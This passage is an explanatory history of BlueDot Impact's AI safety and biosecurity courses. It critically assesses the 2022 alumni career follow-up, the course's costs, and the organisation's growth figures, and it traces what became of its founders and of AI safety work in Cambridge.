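The improvements are easier to find later in the year. By December 2023 the team had drawn on research about how people learn to redesign the alignment course and write new ones on governance and pandemics. Participants could tick off readings on a new course platform, a video system recorded attendance, and software handled cohort changes. The help from teaching experts and the formal design process probably went mostly into these later courses. The collection of opportunities existed by September, when Pour linked to it in the notes for the podcast with Bernardi.

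There is little evidence on networking. In the review, BlueDot quoted one participant who had found a project partner in another cohort through the course's chat channel. People had asked for that kind of contact in 2021, but a testimonial that the organisers chose can't show how often it happened.

The staffing problem took longer to solve. BlueDot began hiring "teaching fellows", who must first lead a mock discussion and then lead five to ten cohorts each as a half-time or full-time job. According to BlueDot Impact, in 2022 two people spent two weeks reading the applications, and one person then spent three months running the course. By 2024, the logistics of a round took about a fifth of one person's time. The saving came from the sort of software Bernardi had been trying to get built in August 2022.

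### The follow-up of the 2022 participants

The best-known evidence that the course changes careers comes from the alignment track of early 2022. Erwan published the results on 20 May 2024 under the title "2022 AI Alignment Course: 5→37% working on AI safety", according to BlueDot Impact's *Blog*.

The sample was the 342 people the organisers had offered a place. The team read their application forms, which included a CV or LinkedIn profile and a description of their plans, and judged that 18 people (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later the team searched for all 342 online and sent them a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 were working roughly full-time on AI safety, an increase of 105.

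The 37% in the headline is slightly wrong, because 123 out of 342 is 36%. Getting 37% requires a denominator of about 330, so the team may have left out some people it could not trace or who never started.

Counting everyone who was offered a place is a strength, because people who dropped out or lost interest should still be in the denominator. The summer 2021 survey covered only the half of participants who filled in a form. The outcome here is also a job, which people are less likely to misremember than how they felt about their careers.

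The definition of that job is loose, however. The team looked for "signs of AI safety-motivated work", and motivation is hard to judge from a LinkedIn profile. An engineer at a company that builds advanced AI might count or not, depending on how she describes her work. Erwan did not publish a list of qualifying roles or the number of people who answered the survey. The people who classified the alumni had also run the course. Other errors would have lowered the count, since the team would have missed anyone who works on AI safety but has little online presence and skipped the survey.

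EA Cambridge ran this round, so any credit for the result belongs mainly to it, although the post on BlueDot's blog does not mention EA Cambridge. BlueDot could claim credit only for help it gave these people after August 2022, and the follow-up does not separate out that help.

#### What would have happened anyway

Many of these people were already heading into the field, so the rise from 5% to 36% does not measure the course's effect. Of the 105 who entered it, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. Two years is also long enough for a student to graduate and find a first job. ChatGPT came out during those two years too, which made AI a much more obvious subject to work on.

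As in 2021, there was no comparison group, but this time the team could have made one from the roughly 108 applicants who did not get an offer. They had filled in the same form at the same time, and the team could have looked them up in the same way. If a fifth of them had turned out to be working on AI safety, the gap between the two groups would have been 16 percentage points, about half the published rise. Some of that gap would still have reflected the organisers' choice of stronger applicants, so the fairest comparison would have been between people who only just got in and people who only just missed out.

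Erwan tried to address the problem by looking at the other 20 people, who had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. He believed that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but in the conclusion of the same post he put the number at all 20. Even all 20 are only 6% of the people with offers, and the estimate depends on the organisers' judgement and on what alumni remembered two years later. People with no career plan often enter fields they did not predict, and someone who applies for a course on AI alignment is presumably at least curious about the field.

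Still, the course was cheap enough that even a small effect would have made it good value. At roughly £440 a student, it cost about £150,000 for 342 people. If it redirected 20 careers, each cost around £7,500. If it redirected only five, each cost £30,000, which is less than a year's salary for many of the jobs in question. These figures leave out any benefit to the 85 people who already planned to enter the field. They told BlueDot that the course helped them find suitable roles sooner, which is plausible, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much sooner.

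Employers provided a little more evidence after the summer 2021 round. Some participants had let the organisers share their details with recruiters through a database. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, Bernardi reported that the research organisation Rethink Priorities had used it to find someone and offered them a fellowship. Open Philanthropy made two job offers that it would not otherwise have made, and one led to a hire. There were only three offers, but it is clear how the course led to them, and the recruiters were well placed to know whether they would have found these people anyway.

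BlueDot has argued that its current work should have more impact than the 2022 course, because the teaching is better and there are more jobs for graduates. That may be right, but the 2022 result doesn't support it very well. The organisers got that result with a fixed reading list and a few open-ended discussion prompts, which suggests the choice of participants mattered a great deal. BlueDot has since advertised its courses on social media and admitted thousands more people, who may be quite different from those who heard about the course by word of mouth in 2022.

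BlueDot Impact has since claimed on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". An "impactful role" could cover much more than full-time AI safety work, and the figure also includes people who would have found such a role without the course.

### From one course to several

BlueDot dates its expansion into AI governance to 2023, but EA Cambridge had already run a governance track in early 2022. BlueDot's first governance round ran from July to September 2023, again with eight weeks of discussion and a four-week project. By the time applications opened in June, the team had changed the name on the course website from "AGI Safety Fundamentals" to "AI Safety Fundamentals". The biosecurity course was new, and BlueDot piloted it that October with 100 people from medicine, public health and synthetic biology. The organisation also moved from Cambridge to London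 that year.

BlueDot Impact dropped the AI Safety Fundamentals name too. After training 3,500 people, it merged its separate course websites into one under its own name, mainly because maintaining several took up too much of its engineers' time.

By July 2026 BlueDot Impact listed no course called AI Safety Fundamentals. The closest current courses are AGI Strategy, on the risks of AI and the incentives of those who build it, and Technical AI Safety, on methods for making systems safe. These correspond roughly to the two halves of Ngo's original curriculum. Most of the courses run over five weeks or five full days, compared with twelve weeks in the old format, but the workload is not much smaller. Technical AI Safety takes 30 hours, while the summer 2021 course took about 35, including ten for the capstone. The capstone project is now a separate 30-hour course with a mentor.

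BlueDot Impact had also started work beyond teaching. In late 2025, with a staff of five, it launched AGI Strategy alongside a $1 million fund for participants' projects. Fifteen of the people it attracted had each raised more than $1 million for earlier companies. The team invited a handful of them to in-person "incubator weeks". Within two months, it had paid out $130,000 for work on AI insurance and on protecting critical infrastructure from hackers. It also began looking for experienced entrepreneurs to build stockpiles of protective masks for a severe pandemic.

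In 2026 these activities grew quickly. BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million in grants, probably most of it within a year, given how little the new fund had spent in late 2025. It also held a four-day "Context Week" to help people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute, and a weekend hackathon on AI tools for making decisions. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco. It had 20 staff, up from the seven it reported in *Work with us* before the move, and planned to reach 50 within a year.

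### The forecast of August 2022

Before BlueDot had announced itself, Bernardi predicted that the new course software would serve "5,000+ people in the next 1-5 years". He called the estimate behind this conservative:

2 programmes × 2.5 rounds a year × 200 participants = 1,000 people a year

At that rate the total would reach 5,000 in August 2027. BlueDot says it trained 900 people in 2023, so he was very nearly right about the first full year. After that the courses grew faster than he had assumed, although the published totals do not fit together well:

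| Date | Number of people | What BlueDot or its interviewers said |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Over 2,000 | Graduated from the AI safety courses since 2022 |
| September 2024 | Over 2,500 | Completed a course |
| End of 2024 | 3,500 | Trained |
| June 2026 | Over 10,000 | Trained since 2022 |
| July 2026 | Over 5,000 | Trained since 2022 |
| November 2026 | Over 10,000 | Trained |

The September 2024 figure comes from the Tech Can't Save Us podcast *Courses on AI Safety and Biosecurity with Will Saunter* (2024), and the June 2026 figure comes from BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. The lower July 2026 figure is probably out of date, since BlueDot published it beside an old fundraising total and still gave London as its headquarters.

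The early 2024 figure of 2,000 is more puzzling. BlueDot Impact now reports 400 participants in 2022 and 900 in 2023, which adds up to only 1,300, even before subtracting dropouts. "Trained", "completed" and "graduated" may also mean different things. For example, someone who attended two sessions could count as "trained" but not as having "completed" or "graduated".

Bernardi's forecast still holds. Even the July 2026 figure puts BlueDot above 5,000 people, one year before the forecast's latest date. If that total includes about 900 people who took the AI and protein courses at EA Cambridge in 2022, removing them would leave roughly 4,100, but removing them from 10,000 would still leave more than 9,000.

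Bernardi also expected to add about ten more programmes "in the coming years". BlueDot has since used at least eleven new course titles. Six were on its list in July 2026, and the pandemics course is a seventh. Another is Alignment 201, an advanced course whose readings BlueDot had recorded as audio, according to *You can now listen to the AI Safety Fundamentals courses*. The other three are five-day courses, namely an introduction advertised in *5-day intro to transformative AI course*, the *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, and a writing course.

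But three of the eleven replaced older courses on the same subjects, and the Fast-Track was a shorter version of the alignment course, which leaves seven. Bernardi had hoped for "programmes in different fields", but biosecurity is the only new field among the seven. EA Cambridge's ideas for courses on climate change and nuclear security do not seem to have led to anything at BlueDot.

#### The alternative protein course

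BlueDot also dropped its course on alternative proteins. Hear This Idea still listed the course in its podcast notes of 30 November 2022, but by early 2024 BlueDot described only AI safety and biosecurity courses. It later mentioned Alternative Protein Fundamentals as a name that its longest-standing followers might remember. BlueDot seems never to have announced or explained the end of the course, but the change fits the narrower mission that its main funder was describing by 2025.

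The alternative protein course continued under other organisers. According to EIT Food Alt Protein Project's *Welcome to the Fundamentals Program by the Alt Protein Project*, Will Saunter wrote the original curriculum, so he very likely came to BlueDot from the protein side of the team. Adrian Hirt adapted Saunter's curriculum for a student group at EIT Food, a European organisation that supports innovation in the food industry. Hirt's version had six weekly discussions of an hour and a half, with two to three hours of reading before each, a format much like AGISF's.

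The student group grew into a non-profit, the Protein Diversification Academy. GFI's *Alternative Proteins Fundamentals Programme (APFP)* credits the Academy with creating the current programme, so little of Saunter's text may remain. The programme's name and its mix of readings and discussion are still close to the original. According to EIT Food's *The Alternative Proteins Fundamentals Programme (APFP)*, the Academy scheduled a round for October to December 2025, three years after BlueDot took over the Cambridge version.

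### The founders and Cambridge

Erwan still runs BlueDot Impact. Bernardi was its AI safety lead in September 2023 but moved into AI policy the following year. According to his profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, he spent the winter of 2024 as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he co-wrote a paper on how societies can adapt to advanced AI. He then became a fellow at the institute, where he planned to work on proposals for governments on the same subject. He also co-wrote a post on BlueDot's blog in July 2024, so he may have left gradually, or he may have written the post earlier. He does not seem to have explained the move publicly, but before the course took over his time, he had planned to do research.

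Saunter stayed longer and probably never left. He was BlueDot's biosecurity lead in September 2024. In October 2025 he wrote *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* for BlueDot, an article calling for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. In November 2026 BlueDot's leadership list had a chief executive and one "Co-Founder", without names. Since Erwan was chief executive and Bernardi was working elsewhere, the co-founder is most likely Saunter.

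AI safety work in Cambridge continued without them. Cambridge AI Safety Labs, which Open Philanthropy funded through EA Cambridge, was meant to give students several weeks of the supervised research that AGISF had left out.

The larger successor is the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a network of students and professionals. Open Philanthropy gave it a grant for staff, events, fellowships and retreats. According to its entry at Cambridge SU, the university's students' union, the Hub runs introductory courses, a six-week "Fast-Track" and a research mentoring programme called MARS. It also holds regular paper discussions with visiting researchers. A similar discussion group drove newcomers away in 2020, but beginners in Cambridge can now take a course first.

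By 2025 the Hub was part of Meridian Cambridge, which offered working space to more than 100 people in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields. Meridian appears to be EA Cambridge's old company, now called Meridian Impact. If so, the organisation that AGISF left became a centre for AI safety research within three years. EA Cambridge also continued as a group, and in late 2025 its events were listed with Meridian's and the Hub's on a shared Luma calendar.
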